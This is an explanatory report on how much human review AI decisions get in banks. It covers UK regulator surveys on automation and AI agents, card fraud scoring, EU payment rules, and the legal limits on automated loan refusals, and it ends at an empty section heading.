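# How much human review AI gets in banks and businesses: automated decisions and checked generative output

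## Degrees of human intervention and how common each is

Banks and other businesses use artificial intelligence (AI) to make decisions and write text, and they vary widely in how much of that work a person checks. Some AI decisions take effect without human review, while others need an employee's approval. AI generally makes small, fast decisions alone, and staff generally read AI-written text before anyone else does, though there are exceptions to both.

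A hypothetical bank customer buys a coffee by card in the morning. The bank that issued her card approves the payment in a fraction of a second, a step called authorisation. No employee sees the payment at the time, and almost certainly none ever will. At lunch she applies for a loan on her phone, and a model scores the application. A high score brings an offer within minutes, a low score brings a refusal, and a middling score sends the application to a member of staff. Late in the afternoon her financial adviser emails her to explain why her savings lost money last month. An AI tool wrote the draft, and the adviser corrected a figure and cut a paragraph before sending it.

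### Scores, drafts and agents

The coffee and the loan both depend on predictive models, which give a score or a class, such as the probability that a payment is fraudulent or that a borrower will fall behind. Most are what the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) calls classical machine learning. Developers feed the model past transactions or applications with their known outcomes, and training adjusts its internal settings until it reproduces those outcomes reliably. The model then scores new cases.

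Someone at the bank has to decide beforehand what happens at each score level, for instance that the system declines any payment with a fraud probability above some threshold. A lower threshold stops more fraud but also causes more false positives, which are legitimate cases that the system flags or blocks as suspicious. So even where a machine decides every case, people have already chosen how many mistakes of each kind to accept.

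The adviser's email came from a generative model, which produces text, code or images. Generative models in business are mostly built on foundation models, which are very large models that a developer trains once on a huge body of text or other data and many users then adapt to their own tasks. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance points out that training one costs so much that only a few specialised firms do it. A bank that drafts emails this way is therefore usually relying on a model it did not build. A draft is also harder to check with a threshold, because an email can have the right tone and comply with the law but still contain a wrong number, and often the only way to find the error is to read the email.

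An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal with some independence. It breaks the goal into smaller tasks, uses tools such as databases or other software, and adjusts its plan based on the results. If a bank tells an agent to correct a customer's address, the agent might find the record, compare it with the customer's letter, change the entry and send a confirmation. An employee would have to do all of this if the model only wrote drafts. Because an agent carries out these steps itself, it can act on an error before anyone has checked its work.

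### Where people come in

Human-in-the-loop means a person reviews and approves each output or action before anyone uses it or carries it out. The adviser's email is an example, because nothing went to the customer until the adviser pressed send.

Human-on-the-loop means the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. For example, a fraud team might watch the share of card payments the bank declines. If a rule suddenly starts to block every purchase at one supermarket chain, the team can switch off the rule.

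A decision is fully automated if it takes effect without a person examining that particular case. The coffee payment was fully automated even if the fraud team was at its screens all morning, because nobody on the team looked at that payment. The terms overlap because "in the loop" and "fully automated" describe a single case, while "on the loop" describes a whole system. The same loan system decides some applications alone and hands others to a person. Passing a case to a person because a rule or threshold requires it is called escalation.

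It helps to ask at which point a person can act, and what that person can change there.

- **Before any case arrives**, people choose the model, write the rules and set the thresholds. Their choices reach every customer, but they make them without seeing one.
- **On the single case**, a reviewer can approve the system's result or replace it with another, which is an override. This is the strongest form of control over one outcome, and it takes staff time on every case.
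- **While the system runs**, people can watch its overall behaviour, or check a fraction of its outputs after use (sampling). They can stop a fault from spreading. The cases already decided stay decided unless someone goes back to them.
- **After the decision**, a customer can complain or appeal, and a person looks at the case for the first time.

An appeal depends on the customer noticing that something went wrong, and on how far and at what cost the bank can undo it. Wrongly declining a card payment for a coffee causes embarrassment. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's Deputy Governor for Financial Stability, described a much worse case in an October 2024 speech covered in The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*. In her example, AI makes decisions for several years before someone challenges them in law, and firms then owe redress on a mass scale.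 People would be reviewing those decisions all at once, years after they were made.

A bank's AI almost never operates without any human involvement. Even when a card decision is fully automated, people are involved before, around and after it, though not at the moment the decision is made.

### The 2024 survey: automation is common, full autonomy rare

Some of the most detailed figures on how often firms use each degree of human intervention come from the UK. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports the results of a survey the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms. The survey, the third of its kind after those in 2019 and 2022, drew 118 responses: 50 from UK banks and building societies, 19 from insurers, 18 from international banks with UK operations, and 31 from lenders, investment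 firms, payment companies and similar firms.

Three-quarters of these firms were using AI. The regulators counted each separate application of AI within a firm as a use case, and the median firm had nine. Large UK banks had a median of 39 and large international banks 49, so any percentage of use cases depends heavily on a few big institutions.

Firms reported some degree of automated decision-making in 55% of use cases, and fully autonomous decision-making in only 2%. Another 2% were classed as "automation with dynamic models", presumably models that keep changing after launch.

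The 2% is a share of use cases, or kinds of task, and some tasks recur far more often than others. A bank might use one model to authorise card payments, and that model might decide millions of them. The survey counts it once, the same as a tool that sorts incoming post. The share of AI decisions that no person examines could therefore be far higher than 2%, but the survey does not measure it.

The results also do not show how much impact the fully autonomous use cases could have. Firms rated the materiality of their use cases, a measure of impact that includes the number of customers affected and the possible effect on the firm's finances. They rated 62% of all use cases as low and 16% as high. But the regulators published autonomy and materiality separately, so the autonomous 2% could be trivial office tools, payment systems, or both.

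The often-quoted figure of 24% for "semi-autonomous" systems is ambiguous because it is unclear what the 24% is a share of. The Bank of England defines these as systems that can make a range of decisions on their own but bring in human oversight for "critical or ambiguous decisions". In the vocabulary used here, that is escalation, where ordinary cases are fully automated and hard ones get a human in the loop.

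According to the text, 55% of use cases have some automated decision-making, "with 24% of those being semi-autonomous". Taken literally, that is 24% of 55%, or about 13% of all use cases. But the two 2% figures in the same passage are shares of all AI applications, and a chart of such categories would normally use one base, so the 24% may also be a share of all use cases. The chart's title refers to use cases, but the label beneath it reads "Percentage of firms with automated decision-making approaches", which would make the 24% a share of firms. The likeliest reading seems to be 24% of all use cases, although the wording counts against it each time the figure appears. The figure is therefore best cited as a range of 13% to 24% of use cases.

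The AI that firms described in the 2024 results was still mostly predictive. Gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees into one score, made up 32% of reported use cases, while foundation models made up only 17%.

### The 2026 survey: mostly generative, and agents on a short lead

Two years later, the mix had changed. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) presents the fourth survey, again run jointly with the FCA. Firms took part voluntarily and had until 31 July to answer, according to Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026). The regulators received 196 responses, including 105 full questionnaires, and published the results on 26 October. The detailed findings rest on those 105 unless the regulators state otherwise, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026).

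Generative AI made up 56% of reported systems in the 2026 survey. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) compares this with 17% for foundation models in 2024. The share almost certainly rose, but the size of the increase is uncertain because the two categories are similar but not identical and the respondents changed. A typical AI system at these firms used to produce a score that a rule could act on, but now it more often produces something that a person has to read.

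The regulators also found that 80% of the firms that completed the full survey had deployed at least one agent, and a further 14% planned to within a year. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the breakdown by independence. In the table below, the numbers of firms are calculated from the percentages, and the last column uses the terms defined above.

| What the firm's agents may do | Share of firms | Firms out of 105 | The person's position |
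|---|---|---|---|
| Support decisions | 80% | 84 | In the loop: a person decides and acts |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% | about 48 | Sets the rules, and may or may not be watching |
| Act with conditional autonomy, needing human approval for certain actions | 22% | about 23 | In the loop for those actions only |
| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% | about 2 | On the loop at most |

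The shares add up to far more than 100% because one firm can run several kinds of agents. Nearly every firm that has agents uses some only to advise.

The 46% deserves at least as much attention as the 2%, which got most of the headlines but comes to about two firms. Nearly half of the firms already let agents carry out actions within predefined rules, though not at their own discretion. An agent may act within the rules without anyone approving the individual action, and by the definition above any action taken this way is fully automated, however narrow the rules.

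Few firms let agents handle money or approve customer outcomes. According to DIGIT, the most common agents help with office productivity and coding. About 16% of firms used agents for automated messages to customers, or 34% including planned deployments. At most 9% used agents, or planned to in the coming year, for any one of executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes. By contrast, banks have long used predictive models, such as fraud scores, to approve payments with no person involved.

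According to Lewis Silkin's summary of the survey, firms widely reported human approval, reviews before deployment and checks on suppliers, but controls after deployment were much rarer. Only around half of firms reported ongoing monitoring, and similar shares reported periodic reviews and tests for data leaks. "Human approval" here does not necessarily mean that someone reads every output. Lewis Silkin lists it with the controls that come before deployment, and Legal 500 describes that group as data-risk controls, so at least some of it may be a single sign-off before a system goes live.

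Human-on-the-loop oversight depends on monitoring. If an agent acts by rule and nobody monitors it, the only people involved are those who wrote the rules and those who handle complaints. The two percentages don't show whether any particular firm is in that position, because the firms without monitoring may not be the ones whose agents act alone.

People who monitor an AI system also have to understand it. For AI they built themselves, 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding, compared with 24% for AI from outside suppliers, where most firms relied on the supplier's assurances and the contract. Outside suppliers provided 39% of all reported systems and 53% of those that firms rated highly material, so firms often have the weakest understanding of the systems whose failure would be most serious.

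Both surveys relied on firms' descriptions of themselves, and nobody checked whether "human oversight" meant careful review by an expert or routine approval by a clerk. The results cover only the firms that took part, not the whole UK financial sector. In 2026 the ten largest users among the respondents accounted for 43% of all reported systems and 62% of the highly material ones, so the figures for systems are weighted heavily towards a few institutions.

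The 2% figure for 2024 is a share of use cases across all types of AI, while the 2% figure for 2026 is a share of firms and covers only agents, so comparing the two doesn't show whether anything has changed.

### Why other surveys give such different numbers

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance collected answers from 628 organisations between October 2025 and January 2026, in three parallel surveys covering 151 jurisdictions. Financial firms made up 352 of the organisations, of which 203 were fintechs (young, technology-based finance companies) and 149 were traditional institutions. The rest were AI suppliers and regulators. Participation was again voluntary, organisations assessed themselves, and smaller institutions made up a relatively high share of the sample.

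Among the financial firms, 52% were at least piloting agents, with 29% still at the pilot stage and 23% beyond it. The overall share was 57% for fintechs and 45% for traditional institutions. These stages measure how far a technology has spread within a firm, not how much it may do without permission. A company that has rolled out an advisory agent to every desk would rank above one that is testing a single agent with the power to move money. The Cambridge figures therefore can't confirm or contradict the UK's 2%.

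Among the financial firms, 55% put the loss of human oversight among their top risks, compared with 42% of regulators. This category includes what the Cambridge researchers call collective forgetting, where staff lose the ability to step in and do the work by hand. The gap is a little surprising, but firms may worry more because they are closer to the problem.

Other counts differ even more. A June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave the agents autonomy, according to CIO Dive. That is roughly 58% of all the firms surveyed, compared with 2% in the UK. Different samples may explain some of the gap, but different definitions of "autonomy" could explain most of it. The two surveys are compatible under a looser definition. If acting within predefined rules counts as autonomy, the UK figure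 rises to at least 46%. Including firms whose agents need approval only for certain actions could raise it to as much as 70%, depending on how much the groups overlap.

Estimates of how many Hong Kong financial institutions use AI agents depend on which institutions are asked. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查* reports that the city's securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial groups in July and August 2026 and found that 30% used agents in their business and another 25% were running pilots. *GenAI adoption in HK finance hits 90pc* (Zhou, 2026) reports that a study by the Hong Kong Institute for Monetary and Financial Research, which drew on a wider set of institutions between January and July, found that 13% had implemented agents and 56% planned to. A claim that "x% of banks use autonomous AI" therefore means little without a definition and a sample.

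### Regulators loosen their grip on "a human in the loop"

At the time of the surveys, most agents still only advised. Firms and their supervisors doubt that people can keep approving everything once agents do more. The Bank of England held three discussions with banks and insurers in late 2025, and its *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records the view that agents challenge the very concept of a human in the loop. Several participants wanted to rely more on testing, monitoring and guardrails on the effects a system can have, which would move people from reviewing each case to testing and overseeing the system. This is reasonable, but it depends on ongoing monitoring, which only about half of the firms in the 2026 survey had in place.

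Breeden went further in June 2026, telling a central bankers' forum that it is "unlikely to be realistic" to count on a person approving everything an agent does, according to *Agents of Change, Indeed* by the Substack writer rationals. Hong Kong's securities regulator has already issued guidance that takes a similar view. It still holds people accountable for what AI does and wants firms to define what data an application may reach, which actions it may take, and how staff can monitor it and intervene. But HK01 reported that the regulator wants these controls to be in proportion to the application's powers and possible impact, and does not require a person to approve every output or action.

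## Card payments approved or declined with no reviewer

Card issuers don't have staff approve individual payments, and the volume alone would make it impractical. People in the euro area made 47.8 billion card payments in the second half of 2025, an average of about 3,000 a second, according to the European Central Bank's *Payments statistics* (2026). The average payment was about €39. About four out of five times, the customer was paying in person and waiting for an answer.

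### From the till to the issuer and back

When the hypothetical bank customer taps her card for a coffee, the request makes a round trip:

1. The café's terminal sends the card details, the amount and the café's identity to the acquirer, which is the bank or payment company that handles card payments for the café.
2. The acquirer forwards the request to the card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, which links acquirers to issuers.
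3. The network calculates a fraud score and sends it with the request to the issuer, the customer's own bank.
4. The issuer's system runs its own fraud model, applies its rules, checks that the account has enough money or credit, and approves or declines.
5. The answer travels back through the network and the acquirer to the terminal.

Approval commits the issuer to pay, but the money moves between the banks later, usually within a few days.

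Visa calculates its score with a tool called Visa Advanced Authorization. In *Security at network scale*, Paul Fabara (2026) writes that the tool checks payments against more than 400 risk factors within milliseconds. Fabara is Visa's chief risk officer, so this is the company's own account. Visa's *Risk Essentials*, an undated product page, gives the number of factors as more than 500 and adds that the tool uses up to two years of the account's history. Visa (2024) gives the tool's speed as 65,000 payments a second.

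A network can also spot patterns that no single bank would notice. If thieves use software to test thousands of guessed card numbers at one online shop, each bank may see only a few odd attempts, but the network sees all of them.

Mastercard's equivalent tool is Decision Intelligence. According to Mastercard's *Decision Intelligence Pro*, the latest version considers how cardholders and retailers are connected, so it can judge a purchase at a shop the customer has never used. It sends the issuer a single score, in under 50 milliseconds according to Foundry's *Decision Intelligence Pro*, a 2026 event listing. Mastercard advertises the tool as using generative AI techniques, but its output is a score that a rule can act on, so for the purposes of human review it works like any other predictive model.

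The issuer makes the final decision, and the score is only one input. If scores run from 0 to 99, a bank might decline anything above 95, ask the customer to confirm online payments that score between 80 and 95, and approve the rest. Some rules apply whatever the score is. The bank declines a card that its owner has reported stolen, and it usually declines a payment that the account can't cover. Customers can add their own rules, such as a monthly limit on entertainment. Many declines are therefore unrelated to suspected fraud.

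Mastercard's *AI-powered decision management is key for the security of global payment ecosystems* describes a service called Stand-In, which approves or declines card payments for a bank when the bank's own system is down.

If the bank asks the customer to confirm a payment by entering a PIN or approving it in an app, the customer, not an employee, examines the payment before it goes through.

### Why nobody checks them all

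Suppose an issuer receives 1,000,000 payments, of which 500 are fraudulent. Its model flags 400 of the fraudulent payments and 0.5% of the genuine ones, or about 5,000. Human reviewers would have to check about 5,400 flagged payments, only 7% of which are fraudulent. This is a base-rate effect, in which even a fairly accurate model produces mostly false positives because fraud is very rare.

At five minutes each, checking the flags would take about 450 hours. Checking every payment would take about 83,000 hours, a year's work for roughly 50 people. Fraudulent card payments average around €100, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus payment fraud losses rise to €3.7m* (2026), so reviewers who checked every payment and caught all 500 fraudulent payments would save €50,000, or 60 cents per hour of work.

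Real card fraud is rarer than in the example. The same article, citing figures from the Central Bank of Cyprus, reports around nine million fraudulent payments in the euro area in the second half of 2025, 79% of them by card. Dividing by the ECB's total gives about 150 fraudulent payments per million. The table applies the same illustrative model to both rates.

| Per million payments | Example | Recent euro-area fraud rate |
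|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payments | 500 | about 150 |
| Fraudulent payments flagged | 400 | about 120 |
| Genuine payments flagged | about 5,000 | about 5,000 |
| Share of flags that are fraud | 7% | 2% |
| Hours to check the flags | about 450 | about 430 |

The workload hardly changes, because nearly all the flagged payments come from genuine customers. An investigator would find one fraud in every 43 flags instead of one in every 13 or 14.

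The issuer in this example wouldn't want to decline everything its model flags, because at the average values above it would turn away about €195,000 of genuine purchases to stop €40,000 of fraud. It could instead raise the threshold. If the model then caught only 300 of the 500 frauds but flagged just 0.1% of genuine payments, there would be about 1,300 flags, 23% of them fraud. About 4,000 fewer customers would have trouble paying, but another 100 frauds, worth about €10,000, would get through.

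### What people still do

People at the issuer choose the threshold and often revise the rules around it. Mastercard says its rule-management product lets customers make over 450 rule changes a week. Mastercard also sells ready-made sets of rules, which specialists write to target particular types of fraud or regional fraud trends.

Fraud investigators follow up alerts after the model has scored a payment, according to banks in the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025). If the payment has already gone through, an investigator can't take back the approval but can block the card before the thief uses it again. At some banks, people get involved only later, for instance when a customer complains.

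When the system blocks a customer's payment, customer service staff can confirm the caller's identity and lift the block. This does not reverse the original decline, so the customer has to try the payment again.

Other staff handle disputes. When a customer reports a payment she didn't make, the issuer may refund her and try to recover the money from the merchant's side through a chargeback. Fabara writes that Visa uses confirmed fraud to retrain its models. The banks in the ECB's workshops didn't let their models keep learning by themselves after launch, so a model that starts making a new kind of mistake will keep making it until someone updates it or changes a rule.

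### When the bank doesn't ask the customer either

EU law generally requires strong customer authentication for electronic payments, which means the payer has to prove their identity with at least two separate elements, such as a password and a fingerprint. But there are many exemptions, and customers went through this check for only 40% of electronic card payments in 2024, according to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*. By value, the share was 64%. The gap is mostly due to small contactless payments, which have their own exemption.

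For remote payments, such as online purchases, the exemption that banks and payment companies use most depends directly on a fraud model. *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of the EU's Regulation 2018/389, allows a provider to skip the check if its monitoring finds that a payment is low-risk. The provider has to look for signs such as an unusual spending pattern, an unfamiliar device, malware or an abnormal location. It also needs a low enough fraud rate overall, and the limit gets stricter as payments get larger. The payment company Mangopay lists the limits for cards:

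| Payment amount | Provider's fraud rate must not exceed |
|---|---|
| Up to €100 | 0.13% |
| Up to €250 | 0.06% |
| Up to €500 | 0.01% |

A provider with a fraud rate of 0.05% could therefore skip the check on a €200 purchase but not on a €400 one. The exemption is never available above €500.

Under Article 19, the provider calculates the rate by dividing the value of its fraudulent remote payments by the value of all its remote payments of that type over the past 90 days. It must include fraud even if it later recovered the money. If the rate goes over a limit, Article 20 requires the provider to tell the authorities immediately and explain how it will fix the problem. The provider must stop using the exemption if the rate stays above the limit. The authorities therefore supervise the model's overall results rather than its individual decisions.

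About 29% of the remote card payments that skipped authentication in 2024 did so under this exemption. Fraud on these payments was roughly 0.08% to 0.09% by value, compared with 0.033% for card payments overall. Remote payments attract more fraud than those in shops, so "low-risk" here means low-risk for an online purchase. The fraud rate is above two of the three limits, but providers may still have complied, because the limits apply to a provider's whole portfolio of remote payments, including the ones it authenticated. A provider that skips authentication also takes on liability for unauthorised payments, which gives it a reason to use the exemption carefully.

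These limits still apply, though the EU is close to replacing the law behind them. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) reports that the European Parliament has provisionally scheduled its final vote on a new Payment Services Regulation for 14 December 2026. Most of the package would not apply until late 2028 or 2029. The EBA would then design new exemptions, which could again depend on how a provider monitors fraud risk.

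### Good data on fraud, poor data on false declines

Card fraud in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) came to €1.3 billion in 2024, according to the EBA and ECB. Customers bore 38% of the losses overall, but often over 70% in Slovakia, Slovenia, Hungary and Lithuania. In Ireland, payment providers covered more than 80%.

In the second half of 2025, the value of euro-area card fraud fell slightly from a year earlier, Cyprus Mail reports, while card spending rose 6.9%, according to the ECB. Fraud therefore fell as a share of spending. Fraud models may have contributed, but so may authentication and chip technology, and the totals don't show how much of the fall was due to each.

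There are no comparable official figures for false declines, meaning genuine payments that an issuer refuses. The EBA and ECB compare fraudulent payments with all payments made, so their data exclude these refusals.

The remaining evidence is the companies' own claims. Mastercard advertises fewer false declines but gives no number on its product page. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Says New AI Model Ups Fraud Detection by 20%* quotes the company's February 2024 press release, which cited "initial modeling" for an average 20% improvement in fraud detection. Fabara writes that in 2025 Visa blocked nearly twice as many fraudulent online payments as the year before and reduced the online fraud rate by 8%. Visa claims on its product page that its scoring tool prevents $28 billion of fraud a year.

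Claims about prevented fraud are hard to check even with full access to the data. An issuer usually learns that it approved a fraudulent payment because the victim complains, but it often never finds out whether a payment it declined was genuine. Some of the $28 billion could therefore be genuine purchases. An issuer could get a better estimate by approving a small random sample of the payments its model would decline and waiting to see which ones customers dispute, but this would let some extra fraud through.

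Banks in the ECB's workshops also reported fewer false positives since adopting AI for fraud detection. But only ten of the 13 participants used AI this way, and the ECB published their accounts without assessing them. The reported improvement is plausible, since a more accurate model can reduce both false positives and missed fraud. The number of genuine customers still being turned away is unknown.

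### What a wrongly blocked customer can do

Critics object that a customer has much less recourse against a false decline than against fraud. If a thief uses her card, she can dispute the payment and often get her money back. If her bank wrongly declines her card when she is buying the last ticket for a train, she can't board, and the bank can't undo that later. She may not learn whether a fraud score, a rule or a technical fault caused the decline, which makes it hard to argue that the bank was wrong.

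The industry replies that customers can fix many blocks themselves, by confirming a payment or changing their card settings in an app. It also says issuers have a commercial interest in avoiding false declines, since a customer whose payment is wrongly declined may use a competitor's card instead. A 2019 Visa press release cited a study by the research firm Javelin, which found that 51% of cardholders affected by a false decline paid the same merchant with another card.

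Competition gives banks a reason to reduce false declines overall, but it protects individual customers less well. Someone whose purchases the model flags as unusual could keep getting blocked, and someone with only one card can't switch at the till. Having an employee review each decline first wouldn't help much, because the customer would be gone before the review finished. A clear reason for the decline and a quick way to correct a mistake would probably help more.

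The new EU regulation, in the text that the Council of the EU circulated in April 2026, allows banks to refuse payments fully automatically, but only with suitable safeguards for the customer's rights and interests. A bank may not treat a payment as suspicious merely because it is unusual. If it refuses a payment, it must give the customer specific reasons and, where applicable, a procedure for correcting the decision, unless another law forbids this. It can't charge a fee for a refusal due to suspected fraud.

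### Instant transfers are faster and harder to reverse

The card networks' chargeback process doesn't cover bank transfers. Under the Council's text, a customer generally can't revoke a transfer once her bank has received the order. An instant transfer in euros has to reach the recipient within ten seconds, and a thief can then move the money on through the accounts of accomplices, known as money mules.

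Mistakes also cost more with transfers than with cards. The average fraudulent transfer in the euro area was worth €1,800 in the second half of 2025, about 18 times the average for fraudulent card payments. In 2024 customers bore around 85% of the losses from transfer fraud, more than double their share for card fraud.

Asking the customer to confirm is a weaker defence here. In about 70% of fraudulent transfers, the criminal deceives the customer into making the payment, according to figures in The Paypers' *What PSD3 and PSR change for fraud prevention* (2026). A customer who thinks she is moving her savings to a safe account will confirm the payment. A bank employee who phones her to ask why she is making it might have a better chance of stopping her, but this takes time. The call may also achieve little if an AI agent started the payment and she knows nothing about it.

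The new regulation would create that time for ordinary transfers. A bank with objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud would have to suspend the payment, tell the customer what information it needs and make all reasonable efforts to contact her. It would normally have until the end of the next business day to decide. If it had such reasons and didn't suspend the payment, the customer would not bear the loss unless she had acted fraudulently.

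Instant transfers would be exempt from the duty to contact the customer, because ten seconds is too short for a conversation. The bank would have to decide from its monitoring and other information it already had, and notify the customer of any refusal within the same ten seconds. In practice, a model would have to make that decision without human review, even though a mistake would be much harder to reverse than on a card payment. Instant payments already make up roughly 30% of EU transfers, according to The Paypers.

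The recipient's bank would also have to check incoming payments before releasing the money. It could send back a suspicious payment, and would have to if the evidence of fraud were "clear and incontrovertible". For an instant transfer, it would have to decide within the same ten seconds, so this check would almost certainly be automated as well.

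## Consumer loans: when a machine may decide alone

A loan applicant can wait longer than a customer at a till, so a lender has time to have an employee read every application. Many lenders still let a model decide small consumer loans alone, because human review costs money and often doesn't change the decision. But a refused loan can matter far more to a customer than a declined card payment, and the law in several places gives applicants rights against refusals that no person has reviewed.

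### From application to cut-off

Suppose the hypothetical bank customer who applied for a loan on her phone at lunch asked for €5,000. Her application goes through four steps:

1. The lender's system collects data. She types in her income, rent and job, and the system adds her history with the lender and a credit agency's report on her other debts.
2. The system applies fixed rules. If she is under age or bankrupt, for example, it refuses her whatever her score.
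3. A predictive model turns the data into a score, which corresponds to the probability that she will default, meaning fail to repay.
4. The system compares the score with the lender's cut-offs. It then approves the loan, refuses it, or refers the application to an underwriter, an employee who decides whether to lend and on what terms.

The EU limits what data lenders can give the model. According to a European Parliament summary of the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, they must use relevant and accurate information about the applicant's finances, and social networks don't count as an external source.

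The lender sets its cut-offs by weighing profit against loss. Suppose it earns €400 if the customer repays and loses €3,600 if she defaults. If her probability of default is p, the expected profit is 400 × (1 − p) − 3,600 × p, or 400 − 4,000p. That is zero when p is 10%, so a lender without underwriters would approve everyone below 10% and refuse everyone above it.

An underwriter is worth paying for only if their review could change the lending decision. Suppose an underwriter who reads payslips and phones applicants can split those with the same score into two equal-sized groups. One group has half the risk the model estimated, and the other has one and a half times that risk.

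| Model's estimate of default risk | Risk in the two groups | What the lender does after review | Average gain per review, before costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% and 3% | Lends to both, as it would have anyway | €0 |
| 10% | 5% and 15% | Lends only to the safer group | €100 |
| 30% | 15% and 45% | Refuses both, as it would have anyway | €0 |

If a review costs €50, it pays for itself when the model's estimate is between about 8% and 15%. The lender would automatically approve applications below that range, automatically refuse those above it, and send the rest to a human reviewer. The €50 figure is realistic, since dotData's *Automated Loan Decisioning*, a software vendor's blog post, gives a typical cost of $40 to $70 for underwriting a car loan. It also says most underwriters can handle 80 to 120 applications a month.

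The calculation assumes that the underwriter really can tell the two groups apart. One who can't would cost €50 per application and add nothing.

Wrongful automatic refusals are hard to detect, as with declined card payments, because the lender normally never finds out whether someone it refused would have repaid. A lender that trains its next model only on data from people it approved could therefore repeat the same wrong refusals for years.

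### How many loans machines decide

Ten of the 13 banks in the ECB's 2025 workshops used AI for credit scoring. People made the decisions with the AI's support, except on small retail loans, which one ECB slide describes as "sometimes" automated and another as "often".

The ECB concluded that a human in the loop "remains central" to the banks' processes, but its chart is less clear-cut. Of the nine answers on credit scoring, three were "other". Four banks said AI supports the decision but doesn't make it, one said staff manually review the AI's decisions, and one had no human in the loop.

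Some banks also used the term "human in the loop" loosely, sometimes applying it to a person who only explained the decision to customers who asked. That doesn't meet the definition used here, because the person becomes involved after the decision and may have no power to change it.

None of the banks used generative AI for credit scoring. They gave development time, cost and trustworthiness as reasons, and relied on established predictive models instead.

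In *AI's impact on banking* (2025), the supervisors' own article on the workshops, Singh, Schupbach and colleagues warn against generalising from such a small sample. They also write that banks aim for more human validation as the risk rises. This fits the arithmetic above, since a mistake on a larger loan costs more while the review costs about the same.

Banks expect to automate much more. IT-Online reports on a survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries, which the research firm FT Longitude ran with SAS and Microsoft. Only 10% said AI makes autonomous credit or risk decisions at scale today, but 25% expected it to within two years and 76% by 2031. SAS and Microsoft sell AI software to banks, so they benefit if banks believe their competitors are about to automate. The question also covered risk decisions in general, so the 76% isn't a forecast for consumer loans alone.

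In the same report, the head of credit risk at Tangerine, a Canadian digital bank, said more than 90% of decisions in areas such as retail credit are AI-based, with very little human involvement. Tangerine has kept people involved in decisions on high-risk portfolios until it has more confidence in the technology.

### When a score counts as a decision

In the EU, the main limit on automated refusals is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's introduction lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

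Many lenders buy credit scores from another company, which raises the question of who makes the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered it in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about SCHUFA, a German company that supplies lenders with credit scores. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, named only as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the data it had used and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

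The data protection authority in the German state of Hesse took no action against SCHUFA. OQ went to court, and the German judges asked the Court of Justice whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22.

The Court of Justice held in December 2023 that it could, if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. It worked through three conditions:

- There has to be a decision. The Court read this term broadly enough to include the calculation of a probability that someone will repay.
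- The decision has to rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's system produced the scores automatically.
- The effect on the person has to be legal or similarly significant. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

The Court also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score, and the lender couldn't explain it because it generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

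Under the ruling, a lender can't take a score outside Article 22 just by having an employee sign the refusal. If staff refuse nearly everyone with a low score, the score is in effect the decision. But as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the Court relied on the German court's description of how lenders use the scores. If a lender often approves people with poor scores because of other evidence, the same score might not count as a decision.

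The Court called Article 22 a prohibition in principle, but a lender may still automate a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if a law authorises it and protects the applicant's interests, or if the applicant has explicitly consented. A lender that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Whether automation is ever "necessary" for a loan contract is debatable, since banks lent without it for centuries.

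### Explanations and the right to a person

An applicant can't contest a refusal effectively if she doesn't know the reason for it. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with this problem in a dispute over a phone contract. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which then failed to explain the assessment properly.

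The Court ruled that the company responsible must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because almost nobody could understand it. The Court suggested that it could help to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. For example, a lender might tell a refused applicant that it would have approved her if her existing loan repayments had been €150 a month lower. She could then correct the figure if it was wrong, or pay off a debt and apply again.

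A company can still claim that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, but it has to give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides the matter.

In the SAS and Microsoft survey, 63% of banking leaders said they would be willing to use a model with little or no transparency if it performed better than one they could explain. A lender that used such a model for consumer loans in the EU might struggle to give the explanation the Court requires.

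EU borrowers recently gained a broader right to human intervention. Under Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive (reproduced by Lawplayer), applicants can request it whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". The intervention includes a clear explanation of the assessment and a review of it. Member states had to apply the directive from 20 November 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2023).

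The directive's word "involves" covers many more cases than Article 22's "solely". If the customer's application falls in the middle band and an underwriter refuses it after looking at the score and her payslips, Article 22 might not apply to the refusal, but the directive's right to human intervention would.

### The UK asks whether the human involvement is meaningful

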